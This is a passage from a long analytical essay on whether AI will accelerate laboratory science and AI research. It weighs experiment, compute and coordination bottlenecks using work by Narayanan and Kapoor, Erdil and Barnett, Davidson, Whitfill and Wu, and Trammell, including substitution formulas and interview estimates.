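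Even in mathematics and computer science, which the essay treats as exceptions, people can become the bottleneck. Thang Luong, who leads one of the company's theorem-proving projects, expects "proof indigestion", with AI producing breakthroughs faster than mathematicians can review them.

### More papers without more progress

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader case that change will be slow. In *AI as Normal Technology* they distinguish AI methods, the applications people build with them, and the adoption of those applications, and argue that each moves at its own speed. They expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* points out that they don't use "normal" to belittle AI, because they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

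They think much of what slows AI down lies outside the AI system. In a later guide to the essay on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that an AI system could not overcome such limits by improving its own design. Their usual example is self-driving cars. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra describes how such a car has to encounter failures on real roads in order to learn from them. Developers have to wait for that data, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. Narayanan generalises the point in slides for a World Bank conference, where he writes that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing. If he is right, an AI scientist would need results from laboratory experiments to become good at laboratory science, and would get them only as fast as the experiments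 could be run.

This argument is mostly about products and workplaces, so it needs some adapting before it applies to experiments. When Kapoor and Narayanan restated it in May 2026, they were writing about jobs, and they cited the need to build products, change how organisations work and deal with regulation. Their view of the laboratory sciences also depends on how capable they expect AI to become. They consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea, so unlike Amodei, they don't count on AI to invent ways around the limits.

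Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *Could AI slow science?* (2025) that producing more research is different from making more progress. The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures available, stayed constant or slowed. In 1970, about 90% of Nobel-winning discoveries had appeared in the previous 20 years, but by 2015 the share had fallen to 50%. In a survey, scientists who compared prize-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s rated the older ones about as important as the newer ones, although science had far more people and money in the later decades.

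Narayanan and Kapoor admit that all of these measures have flaws. Nobel committees may take longer to recognise great work than they used to. One widely discussed measure of how much a paper disrupts its field classifies the paper on AlphaFold, the protein-structure program whose creators won a Nobel Prize, as not disruptive. It seems clear to them that science now makes less progress per researcher and per dollar, but they are less sure that total progress has slowed.

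Kapoor and Narayanan compare the push to produce more research to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the jam. Scientists can read only so many papers, and when too many appear, they fall back on those already widely cited, so new ideas go unnoticed. AI makes papers easier to write, but it also makes certain mistakes easier to make. Kapoor and Narayanan collected errors in the use of machine learning from more than 600 papers in 30 fields. In some of those papers, researchers had trained a model on the same data they later used to test it.

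Accurate predictions can also lead scientists to keep a wrong theory. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' movements very well, because they could correct each discrepancy by adding another small circle to an orbit. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an AI model that was trained on ten million planetary orbits and predicted orbits very well without learning the law of gravity behind them.

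Kapoor and Narayanan's *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), a letter to two US senators, cites a study in which scientists who used AI published 67% more papers than their peers and received three times as many citations. Research that used AI also moved towards problems with plenty of data and away from new questions. The scientists who took up AI first may have been more productive anyway, so AI may not have caused the whole difference. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) examined papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, and found that output per author had risen since November 2022, but individual papers did not seem to contain more figures, tables or theorems. These counts measure how much is in a paper but not how important it is.

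If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the problem also affects AI research. They note that some AI researchers now put their names on nearly 100 papers a year, while the pace of progress in the field seems mostly flat to them. A flat pace can still be fast, like the six-month doublings in efficiency that Eth and Davidson estimated. Their argument therefore gives no reason to expect experiments to make chemistry fall behind AI research. The problem may still affect the two fields unequally, because an AI company can test an idea privately and use it the same week, without waiting for other scientists to notice a paper.

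A reader commenting on a repost of *Could AI slow science?* objected that the essay is about AI like that of July 2025, while the predictions it tries to answer concern very different future systems. That seems fair. The essay shows how AI could add to the problems science already has, but it does little to show that a system able to do a biologist's whole job would fail to speed up biology. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote the essay, also think AI could help by finding errors, and they are optimistic that scientific institutions will adapt in the long run.

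### Does the number of slow steps stay fixed?

Better thinking can reduce the number of slow experiments, but a tenfold speed-up would require cutting most of them. For example, a project might take six years, with three spent on thinking and writing and three on twelve rounds of mouse experiments lasting three months each. AI that did the thinking and writing instantly would halve the total. To finish ten times as fast, the project would have to take about seven months, which leaves time for only two rounds of experiments, so the AI would have to choose them almost perfectly from the start.

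Amodei's forecast doesn't require every project to run ten times faster. He is estimating the rate of discovery across all of biology, which would also rise tenfold if ten times as many projects ran at once. But those projects would need ten times the bench space, animals and skilled workers, unless each used less of them. Millions of AI biologists in a data centre would provide none of these. Amodei responds that major discoveries have often come from small, cheap projects, and that AI can direct robots and people. This is one of the weakest parts of his case, because it leaves open how quickly anyone could supply the robots and people.

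A laboratory that cannot run more experiments can still find more by choosing them better. Suppose it can test 100 molecules a year and one in 50 works, so it finds two good molecules a year. If AI expands the list of candidates from 1,000 to 100,000 but the laboratory selects no better than before, it still finds two. If AI ranks the candidates well enough that one in ten of those tested works, the laboratory finds ten with the same staff and equipment. It can never find more than 100 a year, even if every test succeeds. The gain from better selection is therefore largest in fields where most tests fail and small where most already succeed.

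A reader of Blekhman's essay suggested testing a few low-ranked candidates alongside the top ones to see whether the top ones do better. However, ranking can't prevent the failures Blekhman describes, where the experiment itself goes wrong. If a culture is contaminated, for example, the experiment gives no useful result, even if the hypothesis was good.

Laboratories can also remove some of the waiting. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco start-up that said in 2026 it could get experimental data on an AI-designed drug in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs with AI. To save time, the company built its own mouse facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speed came from rebuilding the laboratory rather than from the AI. The 24-hour figure is the company's own, and a result after one day reveals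 little about a disease that develops over months.

The example also weakens his case, because many of the delays on his list seem to have little to do with biology. Queues, deliveries and approvals are slow because of how people organise research, and a laboratory with enough money can shorten them without any advance in AI. Much less can be done about how fast cells grow and animals age.

Research on ageing is the hardest to speed up. Amodei thinks AI-enabled biology might double the human lifespan within his forecast period of 5 to 10 years, but concedes that researchers might not know by then, because the people treated would have to live long enough to show it. He suggests looking for a reliable biomarker, a bodily measurement of how fast someone is ageing, so that researchers could judge a treatment in months. They would first have to show that the biomarker predicts how long people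 live, which they might do quickly with stored blood samples from people who have since died. They would still need to follow treated people for years to show that a treatment that improves the biomarker also lengthens life.

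## The case that research is not what AI speeds up first

Writing for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary jobs across the economy. They also expect AI to take over many of those jobs before it can take over research and development (R&D). Forecasts of both fast and slow science, by contrast, tend to begin with AI doing research.

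Erdil and Barnett disagree with the heads of three AI companies. By their count, three of the five benefits in Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* are research in biology, neuroscience and economics. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has spoken of AI curing all diseases, and Sam Altman of OpenAI thinks its effect on science is likely to "surpass everything else". Erdil and Barnett accept that a technology that automated all R&D and nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth, but they deny that R&D would be the most valuable use of AI.

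### How much growth comes from research

Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by about 1.9% a year in the United States between 1988 and 2022. About half of that came from capital deepening, which means more equipment and buildings per worker. Another 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity, the growth that more labour and capital can't explain. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes only 0.2 of those points to R&D funded by private firms. Public research makes up about a quarter of R&D spending, but its benefits may spread more widely, and Erdil and Barnett credit it with roughly another 0.2 points, based on a 2023 study by Fieldhouse and Mertens. Private and public R&D together would then account for about 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or about a fifth. Erdil and Barnett attribute much of the rest to better management, learning on the job and the spread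 of existing knowledge.

This way of counting probably understates what research contributes. When a factory buys a new kind of machine, the purchase counts as capital deepening, even though someone had to invent the machine first.

Erdil and Barnett also compare what more labour and more R&D would add to the economy. They use elasticities, which measure the percentage rise in output when an input rises by 1%. The elasticity for labour is about 0.6, which they think is around five times that for R&D, so the figure for R&D would be about 0.12. Doubling all labour would then raise output by 52%, and doubling R&D would raise it by 9%. Some influential economic work assumes that R&D causes all growth in total factor productivity. Erdil and Barnett consider this assumption unsupported, but even if it were true, the elasticity for R&D would be about 0.3, and doubling R&D would raise output by 23%.

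But doubling R&D costs much less than doubling all labour. Erdil and Barnett note that the US spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. If 1% more research labour costs a twentieth as much as 1% more of all labour and adds a fifth as much output, a dollar spent on research labour adds four times as much output as a dollar spent on labour in general. That figure is too high, because the elasticity for R&D also covers laboratories and equipment. Still, it suggests that if AI workers were scarce at first, society might gain most by putting them into research.

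Companies have less reason to use AI for research than for ordinary work, because a firm that pays for research keeps only part of the benefit. Competitors learn from its discoveries, and customers may get a better product for little extra money. Far more money also goes on ordinary work. As Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) point out in *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, US workers earn around $18 trillion a year in total, while private R&D spending is about $1 trillion. Erdil and Barnett founded Mechanize, a start-up, in April 2025 with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI.

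One reader objected that economic output is the wrong measure, since a cure for cancer would be worth far more to people than it would add to the economy. In a LessWrong discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, one of the two authors answered a similar complaint by distinguishing R&D from technological progress. On this view, a new technology also depends on infrastructure, tools and the work of people outside research, both to run the experiments and to spread the result, so the researchers who find a cancer drug deserve only part of the credit.

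That is a reasonable way to divide the credit, but it doesn't show which field will speed up first. A field can be a tiny part of the economy and still become a hundred times faster. The leading AI companies, for example, employ so few researchers that replacing all of them would barely change the wage statistics. To predict the order, Erdil and Barnett need their other argument, about the abilities research requires.

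### What a researcher's job consists of

Erdil and Barnett argue that most research tasks require more than abstract reasoning. AI systems in early 2025 were already good at mathematics, coding and other kinds of abstract reasoning, so if a scientist's job consisted mainly of reasoning, AI might automate it before the work of shop assistants or estate agents. But research also requires agency, which includes carrying out long plans, operating ordinary software and coordinating with other people. It also requires multimodality, the ability to work with images and other information besides text, and enough coherence to keep track of a long project.

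Their main example is the medical scientist. O*NET, an occupational survey, breaks this job into 14 tasks and scores each for importance. Erdil and Barnett judged whether AI could do each task by abstract reasoning alone, which for them includes writing and coding. These are eight of the tasks:

| Importance | Task | Is reasoning enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | Follow safety procedures when handling toxic materials | No |
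| 91 | Evaluate the effects of drugs, gases, pesticides and microorganisms | No |
| 87 | Plan and direct studies of diseases and treatments | No |
| 87 | Prepare and analyse samples of organs, tissue and cells | No |
| 82 | Standardise drug doses and manufacturing procedures | Yes |
| 75 | Write journal articles | Yes |
| 75 | Write grant applications | Yes |
| 70 | Use equipment such as electron microscopes | No |

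Reasoning alone was enough for six of the 14 tasks, but for only one of the five most important. Erdil and Barnett then had the language model GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations by whether they needed only reasoning, complex computer use, or physical presence. They concluded that much of research consists of physical work and tasks that demand a lot of agency.

These labels are guesses, and the answer "no" covers two different obstacles. Some tasks, such as preparing tissue or operating a microscope, require someone in the room. Planning and directing a study requires agency and judgement, but a person can do most of it from a desk. An AI system that could manage a long project on a computer might therefore take over the planning years before a robot could handle the samples. People can do almost all AI research at a computer, so the example shows much more about medicine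 than about AI research.

### Robots and factories at the same time

If AI can do a researcher's whole job only once it can do most other jobs, there would be no long period in which AI research speeds up but laboratory science does not. By then, AI would already be doing much of the work in shops, offices and factories. Erdil and Barnett call this a "general automation explosion". They expect AI to improve mainly because companies build more computing infrastructure, and they doubt that software research alone could produce runaway progress, partly because its experiments need chips.

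Erdil and Barnett expect that even after AI can do all research, it will speed up science mainly by automating other work, such as building the infrastructure that experiments rely on. This partly fills the gap in Amodei's forecast about who would supply the robots and people to run the experiments. If Erdil and Barnett are right, biology will speed up later than the fast forecasts suggest, but by then the economy will be able to build laboratories quickly.

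They think broad automation could make the economy grow ten times as fast as today, or faster. Jones and Tonetti, two economists at Stanford, get a much smaller effect from a model in which automation gradually spreads through the production of both goods and ideas. (This is Charles Jones, not the Jones who models research tasks as complements.) In their model, output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060, because people still do some tasks and those tasks hold back the rest. Jones and Tonetti calibrated the model on past automation, so it may be a poor guide to AI that could do nearly every job. But if they are right about the next few decades, new factories and laboratories would also arrive slowly.

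### Why AI research could still come first

A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, accepts much of the economic argument but expects AI research to be automated relatively early, even compared with other remote jobs.

One reason is pay. The first AI systems able to replace a remote worker may be expensive to run. A system that costs $100 an hour would save money if it replaced an AI researcher who costs $300 an hour, but not if it replaced a clerk who costs $30. The advantage of replacing researchers first would shrink as the systems got cheaper.

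Research may also reward ability more than most jobs do. A much smarter researcher can be far more productive than an average colleague, whereas a much smarter cashier is probably only a little faster. Mistakes matter less in research too, because a group can try 20 ideas and keep the one that works. A surgeon can't do that, so a brilliant but unreliable AI system could be useful in research long before it was safe in an operating theatre. And the law requires a human in many professions but regulates AI research lightly.

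AI companies have data and expertise on their own work. They also keep more of the benefit of research than most firms do, because they can sell the better model it produces, although rivals may later find the same method. These advantages don't depend on AI research being a large part of the economy. According to the reply, governments may also push to automate research in AI, chip design and weapons first, because they may care more about national power than about total output.

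Erdil and Barnett have some evidence for their view, since researchers have been automating parts of their own work for decades, with software libraries, coding assistants and labour-saving laboratory equipment, and science has not sped up dramatically. A reader on LessWrong answered that people remained the bottleneck throughout, because they can keep only a few things in mind at once, can do only a few hours of hard thinking a day, and take about 28 years to become scientists. Amdahl's law supports this answer, because the steps that aren't automated limit the overall speedup. Both sides should therefore expect slow progress under partial automation, and that progress doesn't show what would happen under full automation.

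### How the argument looks in 2026

It has become harder to defend the claim that AI research will be automated late. In May 2025, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu wrote in *How to fully automate software engineering* that engineers had to keep AI agents on "a very short leash", and that AI was far from doing a software engineer's whole job. By September 2026, according to Chan and colleagues, research staff at leading AI companies were delegating core research tasks to teams of AI systems, and some were delegating all their coding.

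In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a Redwood Research researcher puts the chance of full automation of AI R&D by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from about 15%. The researcher expects that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed about half the time at software engineering (SWE) tasks that would take people years, provided the results are easy and cheap to check and the work needs few new ideas. Even the higher figure makes full automation by 2028 unlikely. But Erdil and Barnett thought AI's weakness at long, coherent work would help hold research back, and AI is gaining that ability early in software.

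AI still struggles with complex, messy tasks in the real world, and nobody knows how long that will last. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes experiments in which AI systems run simulated vending machines, organise live events, and manage a real café and shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher asked an AI agent to move an article from Google Docs to two websites. It moved some of the text to one of them but handled the footnotes badly. He gave AI a 10% chance of being able to do the whole task by the end of 2026, though very slowly, and a 50% chance by mid-2028.

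These failures support Erdil and Barnett's view that real jobs need many abilities besides reasoning. But the two also expected AI to master ordinary work before research, and the failures count against that, because running a café and moving an article are ordinary work. AI research itself still includes tasks of this kind. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced people can solve in hours or days. They also say there is no good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate.

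The argument is stronger for laboratory science than for AI research. Better coding agents don't prepare tissue samples or change how much of the value of its research a company can keep. Even if Erdil and Barnett are wrong about AI research, they could still be right that laboratories will speed up only when machines can do physical work in general.

Mechanize's founders now have a commercial interest in broad automation. The company builds simulated workplaces where AI models practise tasks and are graded, and sells them to leading AI developers. In May 2026 its website still listed automating all valuable work as the long-term goal, which suggests that the founders have not abandoned their 2025 view, but its current focus was software engineering. That August Google was in talks to hire some of its staff and license its technology for more than $1.5 billion, according to a Business Insider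 report that The Next Web covered in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*. Starting with software is consistent with the founders' thesis, because it is a large and well-paid kind of office work. But software is also a large part of AI research, and Mechanize's customers are the companies trying to automate that research.

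## Whether scarce computing power limits AI research as laboratories limit chemistry

AI experiments need computer chips rather than cell cultures or furnaces, and a company has a limited number of chips. Testing a new training method uses chips that could otherwise run other tests, train the company's main models or serve paying customers. If chips are scarce enough, a million AI researchers could spend most of their time waiting for them, much like chemists waiting for an instrument.

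Testing ideas on small models takes fewer chips, but the results can mislead. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), a report on interviews with AI researchers, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. The technique works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a company that tried it only on small models might have dropped it. But Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, and that further research could plausibly improve these predictions.

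Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the related problem that some innovations help only in large models. A company that couldn't enlarge its training runs would gain little from them, however easily it discovered them. Epoch AI calls the evidence for this bottleneck suggestive but shaky.

### Five researchers and 900 times the labour

In March 2024, Forethought asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine the starting point of Davidson and Houlden's model. In this scenario, 30 AI copies replace each employee of a company and each copy thinks 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much cognitive labour. Its computing power for experiments and training keeps growing at the recent rate, and it has extra chips to run the copies.

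| Researcher | Speed-up of a large project they had worked on | Progress in AI as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 3 years of progress in 2 years; 10 years in 4 or 5; 30 years in 10 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years in 18 months |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, as a conservative estimate | 60 years in 3 |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years in under 4 months; 10 years in 3 or 4 years |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 or 2 |

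Forethought sums this up as a pace 2 to 20 times faster than today's, though the first researcher's three-year figure is only 1.5. Every estimate is far below 900, and most of the researchers said the main reason was the time experiments take to run. One said that experiments already wait in a backlog, so more thinking would not help much. The researchers disagreed about how the pace would change over time. Researcher 4 expected three years of progress to come ten times as fast but ten years of progress only about three times as fast, perhaps because the easy gains would run out, while Researcher 5 expected the pace to increase.

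The widest disagreement was over how much more a company could learn from the same chips. Estimates of the gain ranged from 5% to tenfold for running experiments at a smaller scale, and from almost nothing to a hundredfold for moving staff and idle chips between teams. Sceptics said that companies already manage their chips very carefully, that competent researchers already choose experiments well, and that noisy results limit how well anyone can choose. Optimists said that a few experiments produce most of the value, so better choices could matter enormously, and that AI copies could read the entire research literature and pass ideas between teams. One researcher saw a large gain in avoiding experiments that run correctly but are designed around a misguided question.

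Some improvements to AI also need few experiments on large models. For example, companies can write better prompts, build better software around a model, or fine-tune it (train it a little further for a particular job). According to one interviewee, a shortage of talent limits fine-tuning more than a shortage of chips does.

Five people are too few to settle the question. Forethought found them through its own professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. The scenario is also generous about computing power, because in a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips stays fixed, and chips running AI researchers can't be used for experiments.

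### A formula for thinking and equipment

Economists have a standard formula for how labour and equipment combine in production, and Tom Davidson applies it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

*Y* = [*α* × *K*^ρ + (1 − *α*) × *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is experiment compute and *L* is cognitive labour, each scaled to equal 1 today. Davidson sets *α*, the weight on compute, at one half. Rho (ρ) describes how well one input can substitute for the other. When ρ is negative, the two inputs are complements, and extra labour raises the pace only up to a ceiling.

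Suppose ρ is −0.2 and labour grows 900-fold while compute stays at 1. Then *L*^ρ is 900^(−0.2), or about 0.257. Averaging that with the 1 for compute gives 0.628, and 0.628^(−5) is 10.2, so progress is about ten times as fast. With unlimited labour, *L*^ρ shrinks to zero, so progress could be at most 0.5^(−5), or 32, times as fast, however many AI researchers there were and however quick or clever they were. If ρ is −1, the limit is 0.5^(−1), or twice today's pace.

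| ρ | Pace with 900 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 3.7 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 30 | No limit |

Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy run from −1.2 to −0.15. Writers at Epoch AI had cited a study of American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of −0.4, which would mean that AI research on today's chips could never reach six times its current speed. The interviews can't narrow the range much, because if chips had stayed fixed in that scenario, a pace between 2 and 20 times today's would fit any ρ from about −1 to −0.07.

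The ceiling depends a good deal on the weight *α*, which Davidson treats as less important. It equals *α*^(1/ρ), so at ρ = −0.2, raising compute's weight from one half to two thirds lowers the ceiling from 32 to 7.6.

The formula also applies to a chemistry laboratory, where *K* is bench capacity, meaning furnaces, instruments and people to run them. With equal weights and ρ at −0.2, unlimited thinking would make the laboratory at most 32 times as fast, as in AI research. The harmonic mean that Jones uses for research in general is this formula with ρ = −1, and so is Amdahl's law with a half-and-half split. In this formula, chemistry and AI research differ in how well thinking replaces experiments, how much weight the experiments carry, and how quickly *K* can grow.

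*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the special case ρ = 0 to technological research in general. Research effort is then *K*^*α* × *L*^(1 − *α*), which has no ceiling. The paper bases the weight on thinking, 1 − *α*, on US data that put labour at around 70% of research and development spending. With that weight, 900 times as much thinking would raise research effort about 117-fold with no new instruments.

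That is probably too generous to laboratory science. Some of the 70% pays people to prepare samples and run equipment, work that thinking alone doesn't replace, and setting ρ at zero assumes there is no ceiling. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* partly anticipates the objection about labour, answering that AI could also do some of the work that laboratories now pay for under other headings.

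### Why AI research might escape the ceiling

Davidson thinks the economic estimates overstate how much compute limits AI research. The estimates are hard to get right, and they come from settings where the ratio of labour to equipment varied by a factor of about two. Automated research would multiply that ratio by thousands.

Studies over longer periods also tend to find values of ρ closer to zero. Charles Jones, the Stanford economist, has suggested that it takes time to invent ways of working that suit a new mix of inputs. Davidson argues that fast-thinking AI could reorganise research in days or weeks. But some of the new ways of working would probably need testing on the same scarce chips, so the reorganisation might take longer.

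The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers compared a company whose researchers all matched its median employee with one whose researchers all matched its best. Their median guess was that the second company would make progress six times as fast. That suggests more capable researchers could speed up progress in ways that adding researchers can't, but it is a guess by eight people about human researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the link between AI's capabilities and research effort as the hardest of its three main quantities to measure.

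*TasteVal* provides more direct evidence that better judgement about which experiments to run gets more research from the same computing power. It estimates this gain as a multiplier on compute, which for recent models doubles with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale of general AI ability. In *TasteVal*, putting that rate into the AI Futures Project's model raised from 51% to 88% the share of simulations in which better choices of experiments alone kept shortening the time to each doubling of AI's effect on research. The calculation assumes that the trend continues well beyond existing models.

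Davidson gives more weight to the argument that researchers run short of experiments, and that chips are a means of running them. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Thinking and experiments then grow together, which removes the ceiling, because it exists only if one of these inputs stays fixed.

A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to a company's largest training runs matter, and that these stay scarce as the largest runs grow. Davidson answers that researchers may be able to learn what they need from ever smaller experiments. Davidson also argues that near-frontier experiments became rarer over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet software progress didn't slow down. This second answer is a strong objection to the idea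 that only near-frontier experiments count, but it is weaker evidence that chips don't limit progress, because the supply of computing grew enormously over the same decade.

He also finds the implied ceilings hard to believe. He thinks a company with trillions of superintelligent researchers could surely exceed ten times today's pace by stopping hopeless experiments early, tuning every part of the system and finding much better ideas. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers, though not all of them would agree. The most cautious of Forethought's five interviewees expected only 1.5 to 3 times today's pace, although that estimate assumed 900 times the labour rather than an unlimited amount.

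Davidson's last and, in his view, most important argument is that the formula describes a process in which the slowest step sets the pace, while AI companies have several separate ways to improve their systems. They could extrapolate from small tests, design better experiments, or improve the tools around a model. A shortage of compute would prevent an explosion only if it blocked all of them.

He therefore thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He expects compute to matter little in the early stages if so, although when labour has grown 900-fold, the formula already gives a pace of 10 if ρ is −0.2 and 30 if it is 0. Though a leading proponent of the idea of a software intelligence explosion, he puts the chance of one at only 10–40%. He defines it as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software) in under a year,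 with no new hardware.

### One set of data, two opposite answers

How AI companies have divided their spending between computing and researchers offers some evidence about ρ. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) assembles 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 and uses the companies' responses to prices to estimate ρ. When computing gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can substitute one for the other will buy a lot more computing per researcher, while a company that needs the two in fixed proportions won't.

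The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage change in the ratio of computing to staff when their relative price changes by 1%, and it equals 1/(1 − ρ). The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Davidson's preferred range for ρ corresponds to σ between 0.83 and 1.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in two ways. With the raw amount of research computing as the input, they got 2.58, which makes computing and researchers strong substitutes. They got −0.10 when they instead used the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is its research computing divided by the computing in its main training runs. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

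The results conflict because computing became cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. If a baker follows a fixed recipe, flour should take up a smaller share of her costs when it gets cheaper. If its share rises instead, she must be using flour in place of something else. AI companies spent a growing share of their money on computing as its price fell, so computing looks like a substitute for staff. But the largest models grew so fast that the cost of one experiment near their size rose faster than wages. By that measure, the companies spent a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, as a baker does when she can't manage without flour.

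If σ is below 1 and chips stay fixed, enlarging the AI workforce eventually stops speeding up progress. Progress can then keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. In their frontier version, better algorithms raise the efficiency of experiments and main training runs by the same factor, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. This conflicts with Davidson's point about efficiency. A company could avoid this limit for a while by holding its largest models at a fixed level of ability and training them with less and less computing power.

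The available data can't settle whether scarce computing power limits AI research. No company publishes how much computing power it uses for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was a third of the amount used for training, for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption in effect holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that their frontier estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio of research to training computing has changed. Their staff numbers also include people outside research, and they pieced together many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources.

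The raw-compute result is also uncertain. Whitfill and Wu report that it held up qualitatively in every check, but σ fell to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements, when they calculated computing prices differently. Chan and colleagues conclude from the study that a software explosion is not possible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but say nobody knows whether they have to.

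Whitfill's later paper with Anson Ho, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), avoids the choice by assuming the middle case, in which σ is 1 and ρ is 0. It bases the weight on compute on compute's share of research spending, which Ho and Whitfill guess is between 59% and 75%, and uses two thirds. This leaves a weight of one third for labour, which reduced their estimates of *r*, the returns to research effort, by two thirds.

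A weight of one third also means that a 900-fold increase in thinking raises research effort only 9.7-fold. In research generally, with a labour share of 70%, the same increase raises it 117-fold. By this measure, AI research depends more on computing power than the average field depends on its laboratories.

The estimate is weak evidence about substitutability because Ho and Whitfill assume the value of ρ rather than measure it. Spending shares reflect each input's contribution only in competitive markets, and AI companies buy most of their chips from one dominant supplier. The calculation also holds the number of experiments fixed. If more efficient software let a company run proportionally more useful experiments, both inputs would grow together and *r* would return to its full value. So their estimate depends on the same unsettled question as Whitfill and Wu's: whether small experiments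 are good enough.

### How many researchers can work at once

Even with unlimited chips, AI research would still face limits. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, distinguishes research from manufacturing. A company that doubles everything in its factory can make twice as many goods simply by repeating the same process, but two research teams that do the same work produce only one discovery. Extra researchers help only if somebody can split the work into different useful tasks, have people or machines do them at the same time, and combine the results.

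Trammell uses "parallelization technology" to mean whatever makes this possible, such as a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a production line at once, or software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the research workforce or this technology. In the past the workforce was usually scarcer, so economists could leave the technology out of their models. If AI multiplies the workforce by thousands, the technology could become the scarcer of the two.

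He describes three possible outcomes once AI does all the research:

- If the technology improves at least as fast as the workforce grows, the standard models are right and an explosion can go ahead.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

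Part of the difficulty is that some steps in an experiment must happen one after another, which Trammell calls the experiment's serial depth. A training run adjusts a model in many small steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, so finishing it sooner takes faster chips or better methods, not more chips. A company could not skip the steps by trying every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion internal numbers were only a 0 or a 1, storing all the combinations would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

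The other difficulty is coordination. A million AI researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and divide promising ideas among themselves. This should be much easier for AI than for people, because a new copy starts with everything the others know and can read their code and experiment logs immediately. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. But copies share blind spots. He suggests a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Further training could make the copies more varied, and he expects AI teams could eventually have a wider range of approaches than human ones.

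Trammell claims only that the existing evidence can't rule out these limits. Estimates of *r* come from a period when far fewer researchers were at work, and they don't show how quickly coordination would improve. He still thinks automation will probably produce an explosion.

He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time, to find the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work. His example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR (2026), a group that tests the abilities of AI systems, has begun to use the same contest to compare the cost of progress by people and by AI agents, counting labour, AI use and experiment compute. It estimates very roughly that each further 1% improvement by people costs $2,500 in labour. However, a contest on a small model can't show how well its improvements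 would work in a large one.

### Where chips differ from benches

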